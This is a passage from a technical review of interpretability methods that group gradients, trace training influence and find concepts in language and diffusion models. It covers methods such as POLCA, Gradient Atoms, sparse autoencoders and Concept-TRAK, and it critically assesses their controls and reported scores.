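Scaling the gradients keeps unusually large ones from dominating, the problem that led VAE-TracIn to select bright images. However, Michaud and colleagues used a narrow set of tokens, keeping only those that the model predicted with a probability above 90% and leaving out those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. The tokens also came from text held out from training, so the groups show which predictions the model makes in similar ways, but finding where those abilities came from would require adding training examples.

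Many of the groups were coherent. In one, the model had to predict the next number in a sequence, and the number was different each time. In most groups, the model had to predict the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. In a small model trained on children's stories, one group involved predicting "time" after "Once upon a", and another involved predicting a noun mentioned earlier in the story.

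The sizes of the groups are less reliable. The theory predicts a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of group size against rank. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. They also tested the method on artificial data made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies they had set. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average. But the groups had a slope of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4, so the method can detect real groups and still mis-estimate how common each one is.

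Michaud and colleagues doubt some of their own assumptions. They consider it unrealistic that a model needs only one quantum to predict each token, as assigning each token to one group implies. Loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and spectral clustering with 400 groups returns 400 groups whether or not this is true.

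### POLCA: separating skills that share a loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address the problem of several skills contributing to one token. They group tokens by how the loss changed during training, but first split each change into parts that belong to different directions in the space of parameters. Their method is called POLCA. For a token x, a direction b and a step from parameters θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the part is approximately

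$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \left(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right)$$

The formula also includes a small correction for curvature. Suppose a step moves the parameters by −0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and a token's gradient is 3 along the first and 1 along the second. Their contributions to the change in loss are −0.3 and 0.2. The ordinary loss curve would show only the sum, a slight improvement of 0.1, and hide the larger improvement along the first direction.

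The directions are those in which the loss has the greatest curvature, as measured by the Hessian at successive checkpoints. Adding up the parts over time gives every token one curve per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the curves for each direction separately, so a token can belong to different groups in different directions. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and leaves out isolated curves. The user has to set a minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters.

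They tested POLCA on a transformer (the network design behind most language models) with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The known skills were the position of each digit in the answer and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. The table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, a sudden change after the overall loss has levelled off.

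| What was clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 0.514 | 0 |
| Loss changes due to single parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with Hessian directions, checkpoints shuffled | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The comparison between 0.514 and 0.973 overstates the value of the Hessian. Ordinary loss curves give one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a set for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports the best cluster from all of them. Random directions give just as many sets and reach 0.902, so much of the improvement comes from splitting the loss, even along random directions. The Hessian directions matter more for finding late breakthroughs, because random directions find almost none. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked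 best on this arithmetic task, so its scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

They then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with simple grammatical labels. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two other clusters moved in opposite directions during training, one holding noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the other holding similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. There is no known answer to check these clusters against, so the evidence that they are real skills is weaker than for carrying. POLCA also needs many copies of the model saved during training, which rules it out for most published models.

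### Gradient Atoms

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, published in March 2026, applies the idea to documents and needs gradients from only one trained model. Most attribution methods start with a behaviour that the user already wants to explain, while Gradient Atoms looks for behaviours without being given any. Rosser used Gemma-3 4B IT, a language model from Google with four billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The method works in five steps:

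1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training document with respect to the 2.2 million added parameters.
2. Compress each gradient to 6,800 numbers with EKFAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation of curvature. EKFAC supplies the main directions of curvature in each of the 136 added matrices. Rosser keeps 50 per matrix and divides the gradient along each by the square root of its curvature.
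3. Scale the results to length 1 and learn 500 directions, called atoms, so that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each document's gradient.
4. Calculate how similar the original gradients of each atom's main documents are.
5. Convert atoms back into changes to the added parameters and test what these changes do to the model.

The division in the second step prevents steep directions from dominating. If one direction has a gradient of 10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, both become 1. The third step writes document i's compressed gradient as

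$$\hat{g}_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

where d_j is an atom and α_ij is its weight. A penalty on the weights makes most of them zero. A document can still have several atoms, for instance one for arithmetic and one for short answers, whereas k-means would put it in a single group.

The size of the groups depends strongly on the penalty. At a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom involved about 2,500 documents, half the collection. At 0.1, the value Rosser chose, it involved about 100, and at 1.0 every weight was zero.

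The fourth step produces a coherence score, the average cosine of the angle between the gradients of every two documents in a set S_j, which holds the 20 documents with the most weight on atom j:

$$\mathrm{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|(|S_j|-1)}\sum_{a \neq b \in S_j} \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Coherence is 1 if all 20 gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular to each other. Three documents whose pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would have a coherence of 0.6. The calculation uses the original gradients, so a group can't score well just because compression made its documents look alike.

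Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. Rosser read their main documents to name them. The most coherent, at 0.725, covered factual questions with very short answers. The others covered correcting grammar (0.672), answering yes or no (0.647), doing basic sums (0.643) and putting items into one of several categories (0.614). Another 38 atoms were between 0.1 and 0.5, and 457 (91%) were below 0.1. Rosser regards most atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

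The coherent atoms group documents by the kind of task, not by subject, so a question about history and one about biology can belong together if both call for a one-word answer. Some tasks have several atoms, with three for grammar correction and five for code. Two others contain responses that ask for missing input, a behaviour Rosser calls refusal. A coherence of 0.1 is far above what random directions in a space of 2.2 million dimensions would give, but gradients from one model usually have something in common, so random sets of 20 training documents would be a better baseline. Rosser does not report that baseline.

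For the steering test, Rosser added or subtracted five atoms at five strengths each. Every atom had its own 100 questions, about 60 inviting the behaviour and 40 neutral. A simple text search counted the answers that showed the behaviour. The table gives the best results in each direction.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
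| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is too large to be chance. The increases of 1 and 5 percentage points are not convincing. Each is the best of ten attempts, and with 100 independent answers, a proportion near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Code fell only to 28%, although Rosser writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero.

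Decreases are also harder to interpret than increases. At high strengths, the atom for yes/no answers made the model incoherent, and incoherent text rarely begins with "Yes". A random change of the same size would show how far damage alone lowers these counts, but Rosser reports no such control. Coherence scores did not predict the effect, since the atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest scores and the largest increase.

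The increases confirm that an atom represents something its documents share. But an atom is built from the gradients of these documents, so moving the parameters along it resembles further training on them. Training on documents full of bulleted lists would probably make any language model write more lists, so the steering test doesn't show that this model had a separate mechanism for lists. Like Siglidis and colleagues' clusters, the atoms describe the effect of fine-tuning, not what Gemma had learned before it.

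### Do the groups belong to the data or to the model?

The analyst usually chooses the number of groups, such as 32 clusters of patches, 400 clusters of tokens or 500 atoms. Some methods estimate it instead. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the number of strong directions in a matrix of gradients, but someone still has to decide what counts as strong. Three atoms concern grammar, but this doesn't show that the model has three separate grammar skills, because an analysis with 100 atoms might have produced one grammar atom and an analysis with 2,000 might have produced ten.

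The groups may also reflect the data more than the model. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) collected solutions to mathematics problems from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed each solution's gradient with a third model, Qwen2.5-Base 1.5B, and clustered the gradients. The clusters recovered which model had written each solution with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 98.7%. The gradients therefore carry information about which model wrote a solution, but this is a property of the text, and a program that only counted words and punctuation might also have separated the two sets of solutions.

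Gradients contain information about the text even before training. A language model's prediction error for a token is its list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. An untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so any two places where the correct token is "Yes" have almost the same error. The gradient in every layer depends on this error. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the first and last layers because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them, but the error also affects the layers they kept. This may be one reason most of their groups involve a single predicted token, and Rosser's most coherent atoms concern tasks with short or formulaic answers.

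Sridharan and colleagues report that the similarity of two examples' gradients correlates little with the similarity of their meaning, so grouping examples by gradient does not simply sort them by topic. But the groups could still reflect the text's length, format or style, which are also properties of the data.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, separate the two contributions mathematically. They describe a token y in a context x by its susceptibilities, which estimate how each part of the model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. They show that this list of numbers, χ, is a sum over patterns in the data:

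$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The strength s measures how much a pattern accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The response χ_αβ measures how strongly the model reacts to that pattern, and χ̄ is a constant. Suppose two tokens have strengths (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two patterns. If the model's response is (2, 0) to the first pattern and zero to the second, both tokens get (2, 0) before subtracting the constant, so they fall into the same group. If the model later learns the second pattern and its response to that pattern becomes (0, 3), the tokens get (2, 3) and (2, −3) and separate. On this account, the groups reflect only those distinctions in the data that the model has learned.

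Controls can show how much the model contributes to the grouping. An analyst can repeat the grouping with an untrained network of the same design, with a model trained on other data, or with a second model trained on the same data from a different random start. Groups that also appear in the untrained network don't show that the model learned anything. Groups that appear in both models trained on the same data, but not in the others, probably reflect patterns that models of this kind reliably learn from that data. Groups found in only one model may be peculiar to it or just noise.

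One can compare two groupings by counting the pairs of examples that both put together or both separate. Suppose a trained model groups four examples as {a, b} and {c, d}, and an untrained one groups them as {a, b, c} and {d}. The groupings agree on three of the six pairs, because both put a with b and both separate d from a and from b. Random groupings also agree on some pairs, so the adjusted Rand index, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

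*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) includes controls of this kind in a test of how well clustering recovers the known skills in an artificial data set. Clustering by a language model's internal activity was about 25% accurate before the model trained on this data and 38.4% accurate afterward. Clustering with Sentence-BERT, a separate model that represents sentences as vectors, was 23.9% accurate, so the trained model did contribute something. Clustering examples by their losses over ten training runs reached 61.0%, but a grouping made from ten runs doesn't describe any single model.

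Siglidis and colleagues' comparison before and after fine-tuning is also a control of this kind. The images and the formula stayed the same while the model changed, and the score located abnormal areas much better after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that typicality depends on what the model has learned, but it doesn't test the division into 32 clusters. Wu and colleagues used random groups as a control in a number puzzle. Training separate models on two known search strategies worked better than training them on random halves of the data, but they didn't run this control on groups found from gradients.

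Gordon and colleagues used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to find 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens. The clusters remained coherent in larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of them also matched features that sparse autoencoders (small networks that break a model's activity into separate features) found in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one small network. But all these models trained on the same collection of text, so the clusters could come mainly from that text, or they could be groups that every model has to learn.

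Rosser leaves comparisons between models to future work. They would be fairly quick with Gradient Atoms, because analyzing the 5,000 documents took about 25 minutes once the curvature was known. The original Gemma model could already answer questions and edit grammar, so computing the gradients at the start of fine-tuning would show which atoms existed before the model learned anything from the new documents.

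## What counts as a learned concept, and how it gets its name

Rosser named atoms, and Siglidis and colleagues named clusters of patches, by looking at the main examples of each. A name like this implies a prediction about how the model will treat images or texts that nobody has tried yet. How to test that prediction depends on the meaning of "concept", a word researchers use for at least four things.

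In PXGen, a concept is roughly the region of latent codes from which the model draws its own samples. In work with sparse autoencoders, it is a direction in a network's internal activity. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a peak in the distribution of noisy images that a diffusion model has learned. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) start from a list of labels, such as "smiling", and train a small network to detect them in a generator's activity.

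| A concept is | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| a region of latent codes | New examples of the concept fall inside the region, similar images without it fall outside, and codes from the region decode to the concept |
| a direction or sparse feature | It is active on new examples and inactive elsewhere, and adding or removing it changes the output as its name predicts |
| a peak of the noisy distribution | Searches from different images of the concept reach the same peak, and searches from other images reach other peaks |
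| a label from outside | The small network predicts the label on new images, and changing the label changes the image, according to a separate judge |

### Regions, peaks and labels

PXGen's divergence works as a test for "zero" only because Huang and colleagues trained their main model only on zeros. A VAE trained on all ten digits would place the codes of zeros and sixes around N(0, I), so both would have a low divergence. To find the concept "zero" in that model, one would need a smaller region, such as a cluster of codes.

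Wang and colleagues search for peaks with a quantity that every diffusion model supplies. The predicted noise, with its sign reversed and divided by √(1−ᾱₜ), approximates the score, which is the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest. They add noise to a query image and then repeatedly take a small step of size η uphill:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \eta\, s_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

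The symbol ∅ means that the model receives no label. The search stops at a peak, where the score is zero. Tweedie's formula gives the average clean image behind a noisy one:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\right)$$

At a peak the gradient term vanishes, so the peak divided by √ᾱₜ equals this average and contains no noise.

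The noise level determines how broad the concepts are. Suppose the training data consist of two one-pixel images with brightness −1 and 1. At ᾱₜ = 0.8, the noisy values have two peaks, near −0.89 and 0.89, which rescale to −1 and 1. At ᾱₜ = 0.5, where there is more noise, they merge into a single peak at 0. In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues similarly saw peaks for individual garments merge into peaks for kinds of garment as the noise increased. The merged peak in the one-pixel example is grey, though no training image is. Wang and colleagues argue that peaks lie close to real images, but they assume that neighbouring peaks are well separated. A peak for a broad concept may therefore be only an average of its members.

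Wang and colleagues tested the peaks by using them to generate new images. They trained a diffusion model on coloured digits in 120 of 160 possible combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. They then gave it one query image from a missing combination, combined three peaks found from that image and generated more images. They used an F1 score to compare the results with other images of the same combination. The peaks scored 63.0%, and 76.3% after the researchers trained a small adapter on the generated images. The nearest combinations from training scored at most 6.5%. For photographs of faces, the peaks scored only 15.6%, less than the 20.2% from adding a fixed spread around the query image, although the adapter raised the peaks' score to 24.7%. The evidence that peaks capture more than the query image is therefore much stronger for coloured digits than for faces.

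In another test, Wang and colleagues used a pink digit on a white background as the query, although every training background was dark. The search kept the pink digit but returned dark backgrounds. Such a search usually ends at some peak, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a concept for everything in the query.

With outside labels, the names come first. Kulkarni and colleagues split a trained generator in two and insert a small autoencoder at the split, leaving the generator's own parameters unchanged. The autoencoder turns the activity into two numbers for each yes-or-no label, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling", plus 40 unlabelled numbers for everything else. Its training has three aims:

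1. The autoencoder must rebuild the activity well enough for the generator to produce the same image.
2. Its labels must match those that an outside classifier gives the finished image.
3. When someone swaps the two numbers of a label, the classifier must find the new label in the new image.

The outside classifier can be one trained on labelled photographs, or CLIP given only the label names. In Kulkarni and colleagues' main comparison, the autoencoder's labels agreed with those of a separate classifier 86.56% of the time, but swapping a label produced the intended change only 47.34% of the time. Swaps succeeded 25.60% of the time with an earlier method, which trains the whole generator from scratch. The agreement between labels shows that they can be read from the activity, but only the successful swaps are evidence that the generator responds to them. The second and third aims also make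 it unclear how far the labels reflect distinctions the generator had already learned, and how far the autoencoder learned them from the classifier.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of labels. It rewrites another model's activity as a sum of a few features out of many. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can produce an image in one to four steps. The procedure is as follows:

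1. Run the model on 1.5 million prompts. At four places in the denoising network, record what a block of layers adds to the activity at each of 16 × 16 image positions. This gives 384 million vectors h per block, with 1,280 numbers in each.
2. Train an encoder that turns h into 5,120 coefficients s, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero.
3. Train a decoder that rebuilds h as a weighted sum of 5,120 feature vectors f, plus a constant b.

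Both parts train together to minimize

$$\|h - h'\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|h - h'_{aux}\|^2, \qquad h' = b + \sum_{\rho=1}^{5120} s_\rho f_\rho$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains features that have been inactive for the last 10 million examples to reconstruct h too, which keeps them from staying unused.

For example, suppose h has two numbers, the constant is zero and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For h = (3, 4.2), the encoder might compute the coefficients 3, 4.2 and 5.16. With k = 1, it keeps only 5.16, and the decoder returns (3.10, 4.13), with a squared error of about 0.014. Keeping the second feature instead would leave an error of 9. There can be more features than numbers in h because few features are active at once.

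The choice of k is a compromise. In the block that most affects an image's composition, Surkov and colleagues' features explained 67.8% of the variance in activity at k = 5, 73.7% at k = 10 and 78.8% at k = 20. Any explanation based on these features misses the remaining variance. The training loss also doesn't measure whether a feature corresponds to a concept, so that needs separate tests.

### Testing features in SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion

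Surkov and colleagues tested whether their features were specific, sensitive and causal. A feature is specific if the images that activate it have something in common. To test specificity, they took ten images from the top 5% for each feature in the composition block and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to each other. The average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random images, 0.65 for images that activate the same neuron and 0.89 for images from the same prompt.

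A feature is sensitive if it is active whenever its concept appears. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, write a name, and then found the 100 prompts closest in meaning to that name. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images generated from those prompts, compared with 6% for a random baseline. In the other 40%, the name may have been wrong, the image may not have followed the prompt, or the feature may have missed its concept.

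To test causality, they gave the model an empty prompt, turned on one feature in the block and turned off all the others. The resulting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's name, close to the 0.21 for images that activate the feature naturally. They also moved features between images during generation, such as from a pig to a bunny. Features worked better than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except object deletion. But copying the whole activity, without breaking it into features, was also very effective. A successful edit therefore shows that the activity contains the concept, but not that the autoencoder has divided the activity into the right features.

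The paper concludes that the features in two later blocks mainly change the part of the image where they are active. But according to the caption of its results table, the larger changes occur outside that part, so either the caption or the conclusion is wrong.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how features change during generation. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using features from the first step, they predicted where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished image. Compared with the objects' actual outlines, the predicted areas scored an average of about 0.26 on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of two areas divided by their combined area. This score is hard to judge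 on its own, because a prediction that covered the whole picture would score 0.26 for an object filling 26% of it.

The interventions provide clearer evidence. Early in the generation process, they could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image, but adding a "cartoon" feature changed the composition without producing a cartoon. In the middle, adding a style feature changed the style but not the composition, and attempts to move objects failed. Near the end, both kinds of intervention changed only small details. A description of a concept in a diffusion model therefore has to specify the stage of generation as well as the location in the network.

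### D-Scope: looking up a feature by its description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, published in September 2026, compare many more autoencoders and start from a phrase such as "red dress". They trained 150 of them, covering every combination of two image generators, five layers, three designs and five ways of preparing the data. To find the right feature, D-Scope takes these steps:

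1. For every feature, collect the image patches that activate it most. Leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 different images.
2. Turn the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that represents images and text in the same space, and average them, giving more weight to patches with stronger activation.
3. Turn the phrase into a vector with the same network and choose the feature whose average is most similar.
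4. Generate the image again, adding the feature's vector to the model's activity inside the outline of the dress at every denoising step.

Direct matching can pick a feature for the wrong word in a phrase. Suppose SigLIP 2 used only two numbers, for "red" and "dress", and represented "red dress" as (0.6, 0.8). A feature for dresses, (0, 1), would have a similarity of 0.8, while a feature for red, (1, 0), would have only 0.6. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried contrastive matching, which subtracts the vector for "dress" first. In the example this leaves (0.6, −0.2), or (0.95, −0.32) after scaling to length 1, so the feature for red now has a similarity of 0.95 and the feature for dresses −0.32.

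An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well and still have few usable features. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough images to be searchable.

Xu and colleagues then tested 15 autoencoders per generator on 1,000 edits, with 100 target concepts and ten starting images for each. They used SigLIP 2 to measure how much more closely the edited region matched the phrase after the edit. For comparison, they made edits using the full difference in activity between the original image and one generated from a prompt describing the edit. The SANA teacher in the table is a slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived, and it used SANA-Sprint's autoencoders.

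| Generator | Direct matching | Contrastive matching | Full difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA teacher | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

The figures are gains in similarity, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the 15 autoencoders. With contrastive matching, a single feature produced 69% to 82% of the gain from the full difference, and up to 86% with the best autoencoder.

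These percentages are probably optimistic. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, so any mistake it makes about "red dress" could favour the method twice. They also tried several strengths for each edit and kept the one with the highest score. Their main results don't include edits with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain comes from keeping the best attempt. The comparison between direct and contrastive matching is more reliable, because both had the same advantages, and contrastive matching did better with all 15 autoencoders on all three generators.

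Editing an image with features that match a phrase can also change parts of the image the phrase doesn't describe. On SANA-Sprint, contrastive matching changed the rest of the image slightly more than the full difference did, though much less than generating a new image from an edited prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that D-Scope selects a feature based on the images that activate it, while the effect of an edit depends on what the feature's vector adds to the model.

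### Who chooses the name

D-Scope starts with a phrase and looks for a feature, whereas Surkov and colleagues did the reverse. *ESSI* (2026), which presents a faster search for features in diffusion models, explicitly separates the two tasks. It starts with a named concept and uses outlines of objects to mark which activity belongs to the concept. It then finds the smallest set of features from which a simple classifier can recognize the concept with 95% accuracy. It treats this accuracy only as a first filter, because good features should also make it possible to remove the concept from an image that would have contained it and insert it into one that would not.

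The simplest way to name a feature is for a person to look at the images that activate it most. Tinaz and colleagues chose their style features partly this way, including features for cartoons, paintings, and beaches with both sea and sand. A person can notice an unexpected pattern, but also tends to settle on the first name that fits. Adding the style features gave some images a sandy texture, so "beach" may describe the images that activate the third feature better than it describes the feature's effect on a generated image.

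Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to name features. For each feature, it received five images that did not activate the feature, a series with increasing activation and the five images with the strongest activation. In some images, a mask hid the parts where the feature was inactive. The names ranged from "Intricately designed and ornamental brooches" to "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". Their average CLIP similarity to strongly activating images was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the names themselves, a practical upper limit. The names were satisfactory only for the composition block, because features in the other blocks had subtler effects.

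Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models for most of their naming, because these can report objects that aren't there and have trouble with counting and spatial relations. They generated images from 40,000 prompts, had other networks label and outline the objects, and gave a feature an object's label if the intersection over union (IoU) of the object and the area where the feature was active exceeded 0.5. IoU is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. If an object covers 100 positions, the feature is active at 80 and they share 64, the IoU is 64/116 = 0.55, so the feature gets the label. The method is consistent and works on many images, but its names are mostly objects, so it could label a feature for white things "snow" and "paper" but not "white".

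*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion itself. The system's text encoder has a vector w for each of about 50,000 tokens, including famous names and emojis. For a concept such as "snow", the method learns a weight α for every token, keeps the 50 most important and represents the concept as

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i$$

Training also pushes this short sum to stay close to the sum over all tokens. The result might reveal associations a person would not have thought of. But the method explains a word the user has chosen, so it cannot directly name an unnamed feature. The vocabulary is also the text encoder's, and it may lack tokens for some things the denoising network distinguishes.

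### White, bright or empty?

Imagine a feature whose strongest examples are snow, wedding dresses and blank paper. A person might name it "white", "bright" or "empty", and all three names fit. More examples of the same kind would not help, because snow, wedding dresses and blank paper are usually all three. The useful images are those for which the names make different predictions:

| New image | "White" | "Bright" | "Empty" |
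|---|---|---|---|
| White lace in deep shadow | active | inactive | inactive |
| Yellow fruit on a crowded stall in strong sunlight | inactive | active | inactive |
| A plain black wall in dim light | inactive | inactive | active |

The feature might also respond only to a combination of properties. To check, one would generate images of all eight combinations of white or not, bright or not, and empty or not, and verify that each image follows its prompt. Suppose the feature's average activation is 6 on plain white surfaces, whether bright or dim, and 1 on everything else. White images then average 3.5 and non-white images 1. Empty and non-empty images have the same two averages, so these comparisons support "white" and "empty" equally well. Brightness makes no difference, with an average of 2.25 either way. Only the full set of combinations shows that activation is high just when the image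 is both white and empty, which makes "plain white surface" the best name.

One could test what the feature does by adding it while regenerating a picture of a red car in a busy street from the same starting noise. If the car turns white and the street stays busy, the effect is "white". If the whole scene gets lighter but the car stays red, it is "bright", and if the shop signs and people disappear, it is "empty". Removing the feature from a snowy field should have the opposite effect. A random direction of the same size is a necessary control, as with Rosser's atoms.

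The two tests can give different results. The feature might be active on white things but make images emptier when added, perhaps because the model often draws white areas as plain background. It would then need separate descriptions for what activates it and what effect it has. The effect could also depend on the step, as it did for Tinaz and colleagues' "cartoon" feature.

A good way to choose between the names is to score how well each one predicts the feature's activity on new images, including some chosen to prove the name wrong. CLIP similarity would be a poor way to choose, because a photograph of snow fits all of the names.

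### Features from untrained networks

Even a name that predicts a feature's activity perfectly doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, yet the autoencoders found features that seemed interpretable, and automatic scores did not separate these features from those of trained models.

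This can happen because a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "snow" enters a language model as its own vector, and random layers transform that vector in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can find the resulting direction, and a person who sees that it is active on "snow" will name it correctly. The name describes a pattern in the text, and the same is true of names for groups of gradients that also appear in an untrained network.

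*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) responds to this result by measuring what a layer computes as well as what its activity contains. It places one autoencoder before a layer and another after it, then calculates the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output feature depends on each input feature. With three input and three output features, the table has nine entries, and six are zero if each output depends on only one input. Training penalizes non-zero entries so that the features reveal simple computations where they exist.

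The Jacobians were always substantially sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random parameters, even with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The new method increased the sparsity much more in trained models than in random ones. This result concerns a different measurement from that of Heap and colleagues, so it doesn't contradict theirs. It shows that features can reveal something specific to a trained network, but not that any particular feature's name is correct.

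The same control would need some care in an image generator. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons and with the main directions of variation in the same trained network, which doesn't show what an untrained one would give. In systems such as SDXL Turbo, a separately trained text encoder processes the prompt, so a denoising network with random parameters would still receive well-organized information about "snow" or "paper", and an autoencoder might find features for these words. But adding such a feature would not make the random network draw snow, so interventions distinguish trained from random networks better than the examples that activate a feature. Randomizing only the denoising network would show how much of a feature's apparent meaning comes from the prompt, and randomizing the text encoder as well would show how much remains without any training.

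## Tracing a concept back to training examples

Most attribution methods for diffusion models score training images by their effect on a whole generated image. These scores are of little use to someone who cares about only one thing in the image. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the Pokémon character. The Pokémon Company would want to know which training images taught the model to draw Pikachu, and would care much less about the pencil style. But TRAK, which ranks training images by comparing gradients, returns pencil drawings of other things.

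The gradient for a whole image mixes everything in it. Suppose a model has only two directions in its parameters, one for pencil lines and one for Pikachu. The drawing's gradient is (3, 1) because pencil lines cover most of it. A training image of a cup in pencil, with gradient (1, 0), has a dot product of 3 with the drawing, while a colour picture of Pikachu, with gradient (0, 1), has a dot product of only 1. If we replace the drawing's gradient with one for Pikachu alone, (0, 1), the dot products become 0 and 1, and the colour picture ranks first. Concept-TRAK tries to construct this kind of single-concept gradient.

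### Two new losses

Concept-TRAK uses the same kind of influence formula as Mlodozeniec and colleagues, with H again for the Hessian:

$$I(x_i, c) = \nabla L_{concept}(c)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{train}(x_i)$$

Earlier methods generally use the same loss for the generated image and the training image. Park and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced TRAK, replace both. Their two losses share one form:

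$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\,\mathrm{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) + \delta\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c)\right\|^2\right]$$

The symbol sg marks the expression in brackets as a fixed target when computing the gradient. The gradient therefore describes how the parameters would have to change to shift the predicted noise by δ. The method uses only the gradients of these losses and doesn't train the model on them.

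For a training image xᵢ, the shift is

$$\delta_{train} = \lambda\, \nabla_{x_t} \left\|\hat{x}_0 - x_i\right\|^2$$

where x̂₀ is the clean image that the model expects behind the noisy image xₜ. This gradient points towards noisy images whose expected clean version is less like xᵢ. Adding it to the predicted noise makes the model remove more of whatever leads away from xᵢ.

For a concept, the shift is the difference between two predictions for the same noisy image:

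$$\delta_{concept} = \lambda \left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)\right)$$

Here c is the full prompt, "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and c₋ is the prompt without the concept, "pencil drawing". Suppose the predictions for two pixels are (0.5, 0.2) with the full prompt and (0.1, 0.2) without Pikachu. The difference is (0.4, 0), so only the first pixel's prediction depends on Pikachu. Subtracting cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. Concept-TRAK keeps the whole vector, unlike the typicality score, which keeps only a difference in error.

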